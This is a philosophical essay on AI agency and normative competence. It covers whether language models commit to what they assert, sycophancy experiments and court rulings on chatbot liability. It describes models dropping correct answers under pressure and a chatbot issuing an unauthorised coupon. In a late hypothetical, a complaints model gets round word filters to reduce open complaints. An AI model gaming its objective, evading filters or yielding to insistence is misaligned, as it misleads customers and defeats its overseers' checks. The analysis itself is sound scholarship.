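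The silent learner fits Sarma's description better, because it calculates a value for each move and takes the move with the highest. But even such a system needn't trade off everything. In the café, breaking a norm loses twenty points, and taking fewer steps in a test can save at most ten. So no shortcut is worth a violation if a permitted route leads to the same goals. Li and colleagues also tested a planner that knew the norm and gave forbidden moves an infinite penalty. It chose the route with the lowest total penalty, always arrived and never broke the norm. Sarma would answer that an infinite penalty is still part of a calculation, and that the planner's designers supplied its rule. The second point is a good reason to deny that the planner understands norms, but it doesn't show that an optimising system must trade every value against every other.

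GPT-5.6 Sol's results don't fully fit the argument either. If it failed because it traded norms away, telling it the norm shouldn't have helped so much. But the café is a mild test, because obeying usually takes only a few extra steps. A model that obeys there might still give way to a user who keeps insisting.

Human brains probably wouldn't pass Sarma's test. Sarma says that a system that gives up a boundary under enough pressure never had one, only a strong preference. But people betray their friends under torture, and a signal to stop has to compete with other signals in a brain too. Sarma replies that people who give way have the capacity to stop but didn't use it, whereas models never had it. The evidence against models is that they flatter users, invent reasons for their answers and carry on when they have no evidence. People do all three, and the shoppers with the stockings invented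 reasons without knowing it. If people can fail in these ways and still have the capacity, the same failures can't show that models lack it. Sarma also concedes that outside observation can't establish that a system has the capacity, which makes it hard to know that anyone else has it.

Some of Sarma's practical advice still holds despite this criticism. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers submitted fake citations generated by ChatGPT, after asking it whether the cases were real and trusting its answer that they were. They should have looked the cases up, whether or not ChatGPT is an agent.

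### An agent with one competence missing

The silent learner without penalties reached its goals in every café test and broke the norm in nearly all of them. A defender of the discourse requirement can say that it isn't an agent. But if the objection is that its ends are not its own, or that nothing is at stake for it, then the objection is unrelated to giving and asking for reasons and would also apply to a machine that talked.

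If defenders deny that the silent learner is an agent because it fails at norms, they have to explain why that failure outweighs everything else it does. GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half of the café tests until someone told it the norm, and nobody would say that the instruction turned it into an agent. A tourist who sits in the wrong chair is still an agent. Defenders can answer that the tourist is able to learn the custom, while the silent learner may never be able to. That difference is real, but it counts against the silent learner's agency only if we already accept that agents must be able to learn customs.

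It is more informative to call the silent learner a minimal agent that lacks normative competence. We would then expect it to reach the counter from a new starting point, which it does, and to walk through a forbidden zone if that is quicker. Still, it is a weaker counterexample to the discourse requirement than the spider. Its task success fell from 100% to 23.7% in new places, so it pursues its goals well only where it has practised. Someone who thinks an agent needs more at stake can also reasonably refuse to count it as one.

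The café program's claim to be an accountable agent is much weaker. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, asks whether an agent built on reinforcement learning can be responsible for what it does, meaning that it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish it. Taking twenty points from the program changes its behaviour, but the program can't accept or dispute the charge. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, go further and treat all agency as a status that people give one another, which they tie to accountability. They warn that companies may call their products agents to pass on the blame. Their view of agency is plausible for accountable agency, but the program's ability to find the counter doesn't depend on anyone calling it an agent.

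The language models raise the opposite difficulty, since they can state a norm and still fail to learn it from the people around them. The newcomer learns from a red cross that somebody did wrong, but not why, and can't ask. A new waiter in a real café could ask a colleague why everyone avoids the bottom door, and learn from a one-sentence answer what Opus 5 often failed to work out in 200 steps.

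## Whether language models commit themselves to what they say

A waiter who tells a new colleague that nobody may use the bottom door takes responsibility for what he says. He owes her a reason if she asks why, and she can complain that he misled her if he is wrong. Language models write similar sentences and usually answer when asked why. Philosophers disagree about whether a model owes anyone that answer, and therefore about whether it has made a claim.

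### A retraction about rhubarb

Suppose a gardener asks a language model whether she can put rhubarb leaves on her compost heap. The model writes that she can't, because they are poisonous. She asks why that matters in compost, and it writes that the oxalic acid in the leaves would get into the soil. She correctly objects that the acid breaks down as the leaves rot. The model then writes that it was mistaken and that the leaves can go on the heap.

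If a neighbour had told her all this, she could have kept score of his commitments and entitlements. The table compares how she would score him with what she and the model each do.

| What happens | How she would score a neighbour | What the model does | What the gardener does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It claims that the leaves must stay off the heap. | He is committed to this and to what follows from it, such as that any leaves already there should come off. She takes him to be entitled to it for now. | It would probably state the same consequences if she asked. | She relies on the claim and puts the leaves in the bin. |
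| She asks for a reason, and it mentions the acid. | He owed her a reason, and this is the one he gives. | It produces a reason that bears on the claim. | She decides whether the reason is good enough. |
| She objects, and it retracts. | He loses his entitlement and withdraws the claim, along with whatever depended on it. | It withdraws the claim, and would probably add that leaves already on the heap can stay. | She judges that her objection is sound and takes the leaves out of the bin. |

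The model does much more here than a parrot could. Denis (2026) argues in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* that such an exchange is a real conversation. A computer model of a storm produces no rain, but a chess program really makes moves, and the gardener's messages likewise change what the language model writes next. Denis distinguishes this kind of exchange from a relation in which each side is responsible for what it says. A model can justify a claim or admit an error in words without being responsible for what it says. On this view, the model produced the words of the retraction but had no commitment to withdraw.

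Another mark of commitment is that a speaker has to defend her claim when someone else passes it on. Heinrichs and Knell (2021), in *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?*, imagine that Alice tells Bob it will rain. He doubts it, so she mentions the forecast, and then a satellite picture of approaching clouds. Bob then tells Carol that they should cancel the barbecue. If Carol asks why, he can say that Alice told him it would rain, and Alice has to defend the claim. The gardener can also tell her brother that she got her advice from a model, but it is less clear that this passes the responsibility to anyone.

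### Answering for a claim

According to Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, no machine can do for the gardener what Alice did for Bob. Their argument has two premises:

1. To assert something is to perform an action for which others can hold the speaker responsible.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.

So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.

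The first premise comes from Brandom, who treats claims and actions as commitments of the same general kind. In one of his examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire. She doesn't grab her favourite toy and run, because she doesn't know what her words commit her to doing. Brandom concludes that she can't really mean what she says.

Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second premise, and Sparrow and Flenady add their own reason for it. They argue that we can hold someone responsible only if it makes sense to imagine her feeling remorse. We tell remorse from irritation by a person's face and voice, they say, but nobody would know what signs to look for in something like a filing cabinet. However, they think their conclusion follows for anyone who accepts the premise, whatever the reason.

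They infer that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it. The person who vouches remains responsible. If she cites only the machine's output, she has offered an excuse for believing the claim, not a justification. She can do better by showing that the machine has a good record, even if she can't explain how it works.

Calling a language model's output "worthless" is too strong. The output can be evidence even if nobody has staked a reputation on it, just as a smoke alarm is evidence of smoke and the parrot's squawk is evidence of something red. On this argument, though, the machine can't provide anyone to answer for the claim.

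The two premises may also use "responsible" in different senses. A four-year-old who says that it is raining has surely asserted something. Her brother can tell her to look again, and she can take it back, but nobody regards her as a full moral agent. Asserting therefore seems to require only that others can correct the speaker and ask her for reasons. The consensus behind the second premise is about moral responsibility, so it doesn't show that machines lack this weaker kind of responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that adults correct the child because she is growing into a responsible person, but then whether she asserted anything today would depend on what she will become.

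They also point out that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop when a light turns red. This objection is weaker against systems that can act. Driverless cars stop at red lights, and a model that operates software can report that a backup has failed and then run it again. Such a model draws a practical conclusion from its own report. The objection remains that nobody can hold the model responsible if it fails to run the backup.

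### A missing ability or a missing position

Heinrichs and Knell wrote before chatbots were common, and one of their main examples was Amazon's book recommendation system. People accept its recommendations as reasons, but they can't discuss a book with it as they could with a bookseller. Heinrichs and Knell think this makes people feel that aliens have entered the "space of reasons", Sellars's name for the practice of justifying what one says. They conclude that artificial systems haven't entered it, because these systems can't undertake commitments and are only sophisticated tools.

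Their more obvious evidence no longer holds, because anyone can now ask a chatbot why it recommended a book and get an answer. Their deeper claim is that such systems seem unable to understand themselves as having obligations to others. They compare these systems to a dog that barks at an approaching stranger. Its owner may lock the door because of the bark, but it would be silly to hold the dog accountable for a false alarm. They allow that artificial systems might one day undertake commitments, but admit that nobody knows which capacities this would require or how to test for them.

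Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to give a more specific account of what is missing. A competent speaker claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate to say it, and that she is sincere. To back up these claims, she needs contact with the world, relationships with other people and an inner life. Monti argues that chatbots have none of these and work only from text, so they perform like speakers without having a speaker's full competence. The gardener's neighbour has at least seen rhubarb rot, but he may have learned about oxalic acid from a book, as the model in effect did.

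On both accounts, present systems lack some ability or some connection with the world that a different system might have. *Asymmetric Communication* denies that any ability would be enough. It argues that speakers are committed to a claim only if they occupy a position in which others can challenge them, penalise them and make them bear the consequences of losing their entitlement to it. The paper concludes that "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", however capable models become. It bases this on Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system settles which rule it is following. But it leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

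A driving licence is a position of this kind. Someone who drives perfectly without a licence is still not a licensed driver, but examiners grant licences on the basis of driving ability. If people admit others to discourse for a similar reason, ability still matters as the ground for admitting them.

*Asymmetric Communication* gives three conditions that separate people from models. Only the person receiving an output enforces standards of correctness, only people bear the consequences, and an output has no standing until somebody takes it up. The third condition doesn't separate the model from the neighbour very well, since his objections also have no effect on the conversation if the gardener ignores them. The first condition isn't obviously true either. If she had said that the acid turns into sugar, the model would probably have corrected her, and she might have given way. The second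 condition is the strongest, because the model loses nothing when the advice about rhubarb is bad, while the gardener loses her compost.

### Competence as a capacity

*Artificial Persons* treats normative competence as the capacity to form judgments and constrain one's actions in light of many different moral norms. On this reading, we test whether a model is competent by examining what it can do. The paper finds a good deal of this competence in the leading models, though not enough to make them persons.

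One objection is that a model might follow a norm without being committed to it. *Artificial Persons* answers with an example from the philosopher John Rawls, who contrasts citizens committed to fair rules with citizens who obey only while the rules suit them. The two groups behave alike until fairness becomes inconvenient. The paper therefore proposes putting a model in the majority in some votes and in the minority in others, to see whether it applies the same principles in both positions. The paper concedes that a model might recognise the test and behave differently. But people can't prove that their motives are pure either, so it would be unfair to require proof from a machine.

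In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a behavioural condition meant to be both necessary and sufficient for having a commitment. When the system's limits change, it must change how it thinks so that it keeps doing as well as those limits allow. For example, a bookkeeper might notice that she is tired and start checking every sum twice. Obeying a norm isn't enough for commitment, and a system can break a norm it is committed to, since committed people make mistakes. This proposal conflicts with *Asymmetric Communication*, which holds that no behaviour could be sufficient for commitment.

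Fleig-Goldstein's condition may be too easy to meet. A chess program short of time can search fewer moves and still play as well as the clock allows, but it would be strange to blame it for breaking a commitment when it loses. The condition seems to describe steady pursuit of a goal, which a spider may also show, whereas a commitment to a claim is owed to other people, who can demand a reason for it.

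The ability reading and the standing reading are compatible. A model could have the ability to give and ask for reasons and still lack standing, like the skilled driver without a licence. But the choice between them matters a great deal for the discourse requirement, because if competence is a standing, nothing is an agent until others admit it to their practice. Before the American Civil War, courts in the slave states refused to hear enslaved people testify against white defendants. This denied them a standing, but they remained agents. A defender can reply that enslaved people still had standing among themselves, but it seems wrong to say that they would have stopped being agents if everyone had refused to listen to them.

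The ability reading also has a difficulty that appears only across conversations. Suppose the gardener's brother asks the same model about rhubarb leaves the next day, and it repeats the claim it took back, that they must stay off the heap. A neighbour who had taken the claim back could not honestly repeat it to the next person who asked. If the speaker is the model, it seems never to have retracted anything, and if the speaker is the conversation, it no longer exists. *Artificial Persons* raises the related problem that a running copy of a model that lasted a few minutes might conceivably have feelings but would be much harder to call a person, because Rawls ascribes the moral capacities of persons to them over a complete life.

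A memory that carried the correction into later conversations would partly solve this. It would also let the gardener hold the model to what they had settled and complain if it forgot. Whether this is enough depends on the model using the correction where it mattered, for example when someone asked about rhubarb jam and happened to mention throwing the leaves away.

### Brandom on machines that talk

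Brandom discussed artificial intelligence more than a decade before today's chatbots appeared. In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* (2007), which became a chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), he looks for an account of "what one must do in order to count as saying something". He then asks whether the ability to take part in discourse can be broken down into simpler abilities, each of which a creature or machine could have without taking part in discourse. For example, a child who can multiply and subtract can do long division by following a recipe that combines the two. Brandom understands artificial intelligence as the claim that some recipe for combining such simpler abilities would produce a speaker.

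Brandom doubts that a recipe could build language from simpler abilities, because of what speakers have to ignore. When someone learns something new, it might bear on anything else she believes, and she must work out what it changes. Language makes this harder by letting her describe endless relations between things. For example, Jerry Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon when he switches it on. A speaker has to disregard changes like this, yet be able to attend to them if they ever matter. A frog never has to disregard fridgeons, because it can't think of them. Brandom concludes that only creatures with language could have this ability to disregard things, so it can't be one of the simpler abilities in the recipe.

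This is a reason for doubt but not a proof, since a complicated enough arrangement of simple parts might do the disregarding even if no single part can. Brandom also distinguishes recipes from training. Children learn to talk by adjusting to how adults respond to what they do, not by combining simpler skills according to instructions, and the result depends on what human children happen to be like. So he can deny that anyone could program a speaker from simple parts and still accept that something could learn to speak.

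Language models don't clearly fall on either side of this distinction. They acquire their abilities by training, but a finished model runs as a very long series of multiplications and additions, none of which is a move in discourse. If such a model can give and ask for reasons, then discourse can be broken down into simpler steps after all. Brandom could instead conclude that the model isn't taking part in discourse, because its steps are so simple. Deciding between these conclusions requires a way to recognise participants in discourse that doesn't depend on his argument.

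Heinrichs and Knell report that in his 2008 book Brandom regards the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, as quite appropriate. They suspect he does so because he thinks that being disposed to sanction someone can be enough to treat them as committed. They object that much conversation consists of greetings and compliments that nobody expects to have to justify. Their objection holds against a test made up of small talk, but an examiner could spend the whole test demanding reasons. *Artificial Persons* cites a 2026 paper in which Simonelli defends an account of understanding based on inference, which would allow AI systems to understand concepts without having feelings. So people who share Brandom's approach to meaning disagree about whether machines can mean anything.

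### Models under challenge

If competence is an ability, a model that has it should keep a claim when somebody merely insists that it is wrong, and give it up when somebody shows that it is. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, includes this among six capacities needed to answer for one's beliefs. A speaker must guide itself by the norms of a practice, form commitments about what is so, keep them over time, notice conflicts between them, revise them when they prove mistaken, and explain all this when asked. Rousse accepts that language models adjust their outputs to the conversation with remarkable sophistication. The question is whether a model revises a claim because someone has shown it to be mistaken, or simply shifts in response to new input.

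*SycEval* (2025), by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in a conversation similar to the gardener's. Each model answered questions in mathematics and medicine and then received a rebuttal, which supported the right answer if the model had been wrong and a wrong answer if it had been right. Some rebuttals simply contradicted the model, while others gave an argument or cited a source.

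The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, moving to the right answer in 43.5% of all cases and to a wrong one in 14.7%. The 14.7% figure understates how easily the models gave up a correct answer, because many cases began with a wrong answer. Simple contradiction was the most effective kind of rebuttal for moving models to the right answer, and citations were the most effective for moving them to a wrong one.

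Simple contradiction gave the models no reasons, so its success counts against the claim that they were responding to reasons. It may still have made them work through the problem again, as a pupil does when a teacher says "Are you sure?" The effect of the citations is also ambiguous, because someone who can't look up a source has some reason to trust it. A person might therefore give way to the same rebuttal without being spineless.

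Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving an answer makes a model more likely to keep it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, they had models choose between two answers, showed them advice from another model, and let them choose again. They showed the model its own first answer on some trials and hid it on others, which researchers can't do with people, who remember what they said. The models changed their minds less often when they could see their first answer. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed with them.

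The first finding resembles keeping a commitment over time, which Rousse requires. But having said something isn't evidence that it is true, and a person who defends a view only because he has already stated it is being stubborn. A good scorekeeper would also give advice its proper weight whether or not it was welcome. The models therefore had something like a tendency to stand by what they had said, but they weren't good at telling when they should.

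Models show a similar weakness in longer conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared models given complete instructions at once with models given them piece by piece. Across six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models often guessed at a solution early and then relied on it too heavily as more details arrived. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly kept relying on a false guess in the café.

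*Artificial Persons* claims that leading models already have considerable normative competence. These results suggest that the competence is real but patchy, at least in the models tested in 2025, and later models may do better. They don't show that models lack it altogether, because people also give in to confident critics and cling to first guesses. A sharper experiment would have a model defend the same claim against a bare denial, a bad argument and a good argument. The researchers would then ask about something that depended on the claim, such as the leaves already on the heap. If the model retracted the claim only in response to the good argument, and also changed its answer about those leaves, we could hardly describe the model as merely shifting with its input.

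### Testing for standing

None of these experiments could count for or against *Asymmetric Communication*, because they measure patterns of answers, and a speaker's standing isn't a pattern of answers. A defender of that view therefore needs another way to tell who has standing. The obvious test is whether members of the practice treat the speaker as committed to what it says, but this is circular, because they should treat it that way only if it has standing.

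Suppose the gardener does treat the model as committed. She reminds it of its earlier claim, demands a reason and complains when the reason is bad. If this is enough to give the model standing, then many models already have it, just as the ticket-taker makes a ticket authorising by treating it as authorising. If it isn't enough, she must be making a mistake, and a defender has to explain what the mistake is. The defender can't simply reply that the model lacks standing, because the test was supposed to determine whether it does.

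The best answer is that her complaint has no consequences for the model. That is because of how people have set things up, and they could change it. A hospital might keep a record of what its diagnostic model asserts, under one name kept through every update. After a run of bad answers about a disease, the model would lose permission to advise on it, and doctors could no longer cite the model on that disease. To regain permission, the model would have to explain its errors to a panel and then do better on new cases.

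Sparrow and Flenady would say that the hospital was still vouching for a tool, only in a more elaborate way, and that its staff would still have to answer to the patients. They would be right if the model just kept producing answers for other people to sort. But suppose the model checked the record before it spoke, declined to answer where it had lost permission, and challenged the panel's decisions when it considered them unfair. The hospital could then observe the model's part in the arrangement as well as the arrangement itself. Anyone who denied that the model had any standing would have to name a further requirement, such as the capacity for remorse, and explain why a speaker needs it.

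## A company held to its chatbot's promise

Courts have already had to decide who is responsible for what a chatbot writes. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of their ticket being issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after the journey.

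In February 2023 an employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won most of the claim. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why.

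Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting in effect that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected this because the chatbot was only part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, reasonable care but gave false information without taking that care, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money. The airline pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the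 difference between the full and reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

This didn't require him to decide whether the chatbot had promised or even asserted anything. A railway company could be liable in the same way for a careless misprint in a timetable. Moffatt got roughly what the chatbot's reply had offered, but he got it because the airline had been careless, not because it had to keep the chatbot's promise.

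### Later rulings

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, heard a more developed version of the airline's argument. Someone had asked the chatbot on a cosmetic treatment company's website whether the company's two managing directors, who work there as doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot wrote that they were and offered an appointment. Neither had completed any specialist training. According to the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so nobody could trace its answers to a human decision, and that its developers had trained it only on accurate texts.

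The court accepted that no human had decided on the individual answers. But people had decided to put the chatbot on the website, and the company could control it. After the complaint, the company had told the chatbot to answer neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The false answers then stopped. The court concluded that the chatbot was a technical means the company used to communicate with customers. It allowed an appeal.

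The argument from control would be weaker if the company had been unable to correct the chatbot. The argument from the company's decision to use it would still apply, and might be stronger, because letting a system speak for you is more reckless if you can't correct it.

Google made a different argument in a case that a Munich court decided later that month, saying that it was only displaying other people's information. Its AI-generated search summaries had accused two publishing companies of running scams, apparently by confusing them with other firms. The court, LG München I (2026), attributed the statements to Google and ordered it to stop making most of them. According to ASIS International, the judges thought that the summaries contained new statements rather than lists of links, and that a warning to check the information did not protect Google.

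A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A user had asked a language model about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he challenged this, the model promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost. According to City News Service, the court held that an artificial intelligence has no capacity for civil rights and so cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent. The promise therefore did not bind the developer. Sixth Tone reports that neither side appealed.

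The Hangzhou and Canadian rulings conflict less than they seem to. Moffatt relied on an airline's chatbot for information about that airline's fares, whereas the Chinese user asked a general-purpose model about a campus its provider did not run. The lawyer Ivy Liang explains that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault, and that providers with clear warnings and reasonable safeguards have so far defended themselves successfully. Rivers also asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and none of these courts held a chatbot itself answerable for what it wrote.

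DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) predicts that courts will treat companies as in effect strictly liable for their own chatbots' statements, though it notes that no high court has ruled. Legislators may settle the matter first. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used "autonomously caused the harm", but they can still dispute causation and whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

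### The chatbot, the staff and the company

Lawyers use "agent" for someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them in this sense, and that the law should treat them that way. Treating its chatbot as an agent would not have helped Air Canada, because companies are generally responsible for what their agents say on the job. But this doesn't settle how far a chatbot's authority extends. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a chatbot that generated a coupon for an 80% discount it had no authority to offer. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A human salesman who exceeds his real authority can still bind a business if the business has made it reasonable for customers to think he has the authority he claims.

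Legal agency doesn't settle whether the chatbot was an agent in any of the philosophers' senses. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and answering questions about fares is weak evidence that a system has ends of its own. The chatbot in Hamm offered an appointment at the end of each answer, but it could do that without pursuing appointments. Trying another approach when customers declined would be better evidence. Without such evidence, neither chatbot clearly qualifies even as a minimal agent, and neither could be held to an answer.

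The airline's employees were agents in all three senses, but nobody showed that any of them had given Moffatt the false information. One employee had quoted a reduced fare of about 380 dollars by telephone, but there was no evidence that this employee had mentioned claiming it later. Somebody may have been careless in setting up or checking the chatbot, and a manager could properly ask that person for an explanation. But the tribunal didn't need to identify that person to hold the airline liable.

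The airline shows that something can answer for its claims without being organised like a person. It has no single memory or point of view, and its website gave contradictory information. Moffatt could still challenge it, and it could respond by giving reasons, admitting a mistake and arranging to correct the chatbot. The tribunal criticised it for relying on contract terms without producing them, which makes sense only if the airline was obliged to give reasons.

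Holding only individuals responsible can also mean that nobody is held responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but its prosecution for manslaughter failed because English law then required a sufficiently senior individual to be at fault. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the disaster to argue that we need to hold companies responsible as well as the people in them.

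### Three directors who cannot just count votes

A company is answerable only if it can keep its claims consistent, and majority voting does not guarantee this. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose an airline's three directors consider a claim like Moffatt's. They agree that the airline owes a refund if and only if the chatbot's message offered one and the airline must honour such offers.

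| Director | Did the message offer a refund? | Must the airline honour such offers? | Does it owe the refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. If the passenger asks why the airline won't pay, the airline can't give an answer that fits its own votes, because it has accepted that the message offered a refund and that it must honour such offers.

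Changing the size of the majority doesn't help. Suppose the directors want a rule that gives each of them an equal vote, treats every proposition the same way, and always accepts either a proposition or its opposite. If two votes are enough to accept a proposition, the board accepts the two premises and also accepts that it owes nothing, which is a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, the board must reject both the claim that the message offered a refund and the claim that it owes nothing. It must then accept that the message offered no refund and that it owes one anyway, which is also a contradiction, because it owes a refund only if the message offered one. List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002.

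The board could avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows from them. The airline would then pay, although Boris and Clara both think it owes nothing. Or the directors could take a provisional vote, notice the conflict and reconsider one of the three questions. Either way, someone has to keep track of what the airline has accepted and what this commits it to. In practice the votes may be months apart, so the board also needs minutes and a policy of respecting them.

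This is scorekeeping, done jointly by several people using written records. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with Tomasello's work on how individuals come to share intentions, and asks whether groups really exist. In the dilemma, a board that votes on premises gives the airline a position on the refund that most of its directors don't hold, so we can't find out what the airline is committed to just by asking each director whether it should pay. This gives List and Pettit a good reply to a sceptic who sees only individuals coordinating.

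### List's comparison with artificial systems

In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), List argues that companies and artificial systems raise similar problems, since both can pursue goals and affect people without being human. He calls something an intentional agent if it meets three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, as beliefs do.
- It has states that motivate it, as desires or goals do.
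- It can act on its surroundings on the basis of both.

An airline represents its fares and bookings in records, aims to make a profit, and changes its prices accordingly. Some artificial systems may meet these conditions too. Language isn't one of the conditions, so List's account doesn't require an agent to give and ask for reasons, although Brandom would say that such representations and aims lack content of their own.

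On List's account, an agent is responsible only if it can also judge which of its options are right or wrong and act on that judgment, has access to the relevant information, and controls which option it takes. Air Canada could have considered whether it was fair to refuse Moffatt, knew its own policy, and could have paid. Its chatbot gave out false information about the policy, and nothing in the decision suggests that it could issue a refund. Engineers could give a later chatbot accurate records and the power to pay, but it would still need to be able to judge how it ought to use them.

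In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) takes a similar approach to freedom. He says we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose, rather than look for a mysterious property or expect its algorithms to be random. This works well for deciding how to explain a system's behaviour, but it is less clear that it tells us whom to blame. A chess program may be easiest to explain as choosing between moves, but nobody would blame it for winning. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List's account and raises the worry that people will use algorithms to evade responsibility.

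### Whose competence it is

A defender of the discourse requirement may object that a company has no competence of its own. Air Canada could apologise only because an employee could write an apology. A company's punishment may also fall on someone else. If the cosmetic company breaks the Hamm court's order, it faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros, but its managing directors would serve any detention. Someone who thinks responsibility requires a capacity for remorse could say that a company has this capacity, too, only through its members.

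The objection is right that a company depends on people, but the company's competence depends on how those people work together as well as on what each of them can do. Three directors who each reason perfectly can still make contradictory decisions as a board, and good board procedures can correct for directors who forget what they decided last month.

A chatbot may seem to borrow its competence in the same way, from its designers and from the people whose writing it learned from. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) quotes the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who holds that artefacts have only the intentionality that their designers put into them. But if all Air Canada's employees resigned, nobody could answer a complaint, whereas a language model could go on answering questions without the engineers who built it, as long as its computers kept running.

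In this respect the chatbot is more like a pupil whose teachers have died than like a company. We don't say that the pupil's arithmetic belongs to her teachers, so that a model got its abilities from people doesn't show that they aren't its own. The objection from borrowing is therefore stronger against the company than against the chatbot. Yet only the company can answer for its claims, partly because it still has people who can look into a complaint, change a policy and pay what it owes.

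It is harder to say whether those people must themselves be conscious or accountable. Suppose an airline replaced its directors and clerks one by one with language models, but kept its money, records and procedures. If the models did the work equally well, passengers could still complain and receive reasons and refunds. If accountability depends on organisation, the airline would be as accountable as before, but if it depends on remorse, the airline would have stopped being accountable when the last human left.

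Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that existing companies can't settle this, because they have conscious members. She argues that something with no consciousness at all could still be a moral agent if it could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. If she is right, the airline without humans could be accountable, but only if its models or the organisation as a whole had these abilities. She doesn't claim that existing AI systems possess concepts.

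### Predicting a system and blaming it

The neighbour whose canary was killed needs to know what cats do to protect his next canary, but he has to speak to the cat's owner to get compensation for the last one. People who deal with artificial systems also have to ask both what a system is pursuing and who is responsible for it.

Suppose an airline uses a language model to handle complaints and trains it to keep the number of open complaints low. The model starts promising refunds, because passengers who expect one stop writing. The staff add a filter that blocks the word "refund", and the model starts promising "full repayment". They block that too, and it starts asking for documents that passengers are unlikely to have. The staff will keep adding filters if they treat each message as a separate error. If they instead see the model as pursuing fewer open complaints, they can expect it to get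 around each new filter, and they will change what they reward or limit what it can do.

Denying agency to a system that pursues goals therefore leads people to choose the wrong safeguards. The filter in the Hamm case apparently worked, presumably because the chatbot wasn't pursuing the goal of making people believe the doctors were specialists. The staff can find out which kind of system they have by blocking one route and watching what it does next. They don't have to decide whether it has beliefs in Brandom's sense or could justify itself to a passenger.

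A passenger may reasonably rely on the model's information if it has a good record, as she might rely on a timetable, but she would still need someone to complain to if it were wrong. Blaming the model or accepting its promise requires much more. A promise of repayment is worth something only if whoever makes it can pay or commit somebody else to paying.

If people treated a chatbot as accountable when it could not bear the responsibility, the injured person would usually lose out. Moffatt would have had a claim against something with no money and no power to issue refunds. The airline would also have had less reason to correct the chatbot, and other companies might have learned to make doubtful claims through chatbots. The dealership BMW Toronto came closer to the right response in 2026. The Drive reports that its chatbot had mistakenly offered a man the amount he owed, 27,162.79 Canadian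 dollars, for his car. The sales manager blamed a miscommunication by an employee, but the dealership honoured the offer after journalists contacted it.

Giving the chatbot money would solve only part of the problem. A company could set aside a fund in its chatbot's name, and a court could order payment from it. But courts have long allowed people to sue ships, and losing a case does not make a ship answerable for anything. The chatbot would also need to be able to understand a complaint, change its behavior in response, and keep to the change in later conversations.

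Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far people should include machines in practices such as blame and praise, instead of asking what moral agency requires. This is sensible for accountability, because people can partly decide who answers to whom, as they did when they gave companies legal standing. It works less well for prediction, because agreeing on how to treat the complaints model wouldn't change what it does when it reaches the next filter.

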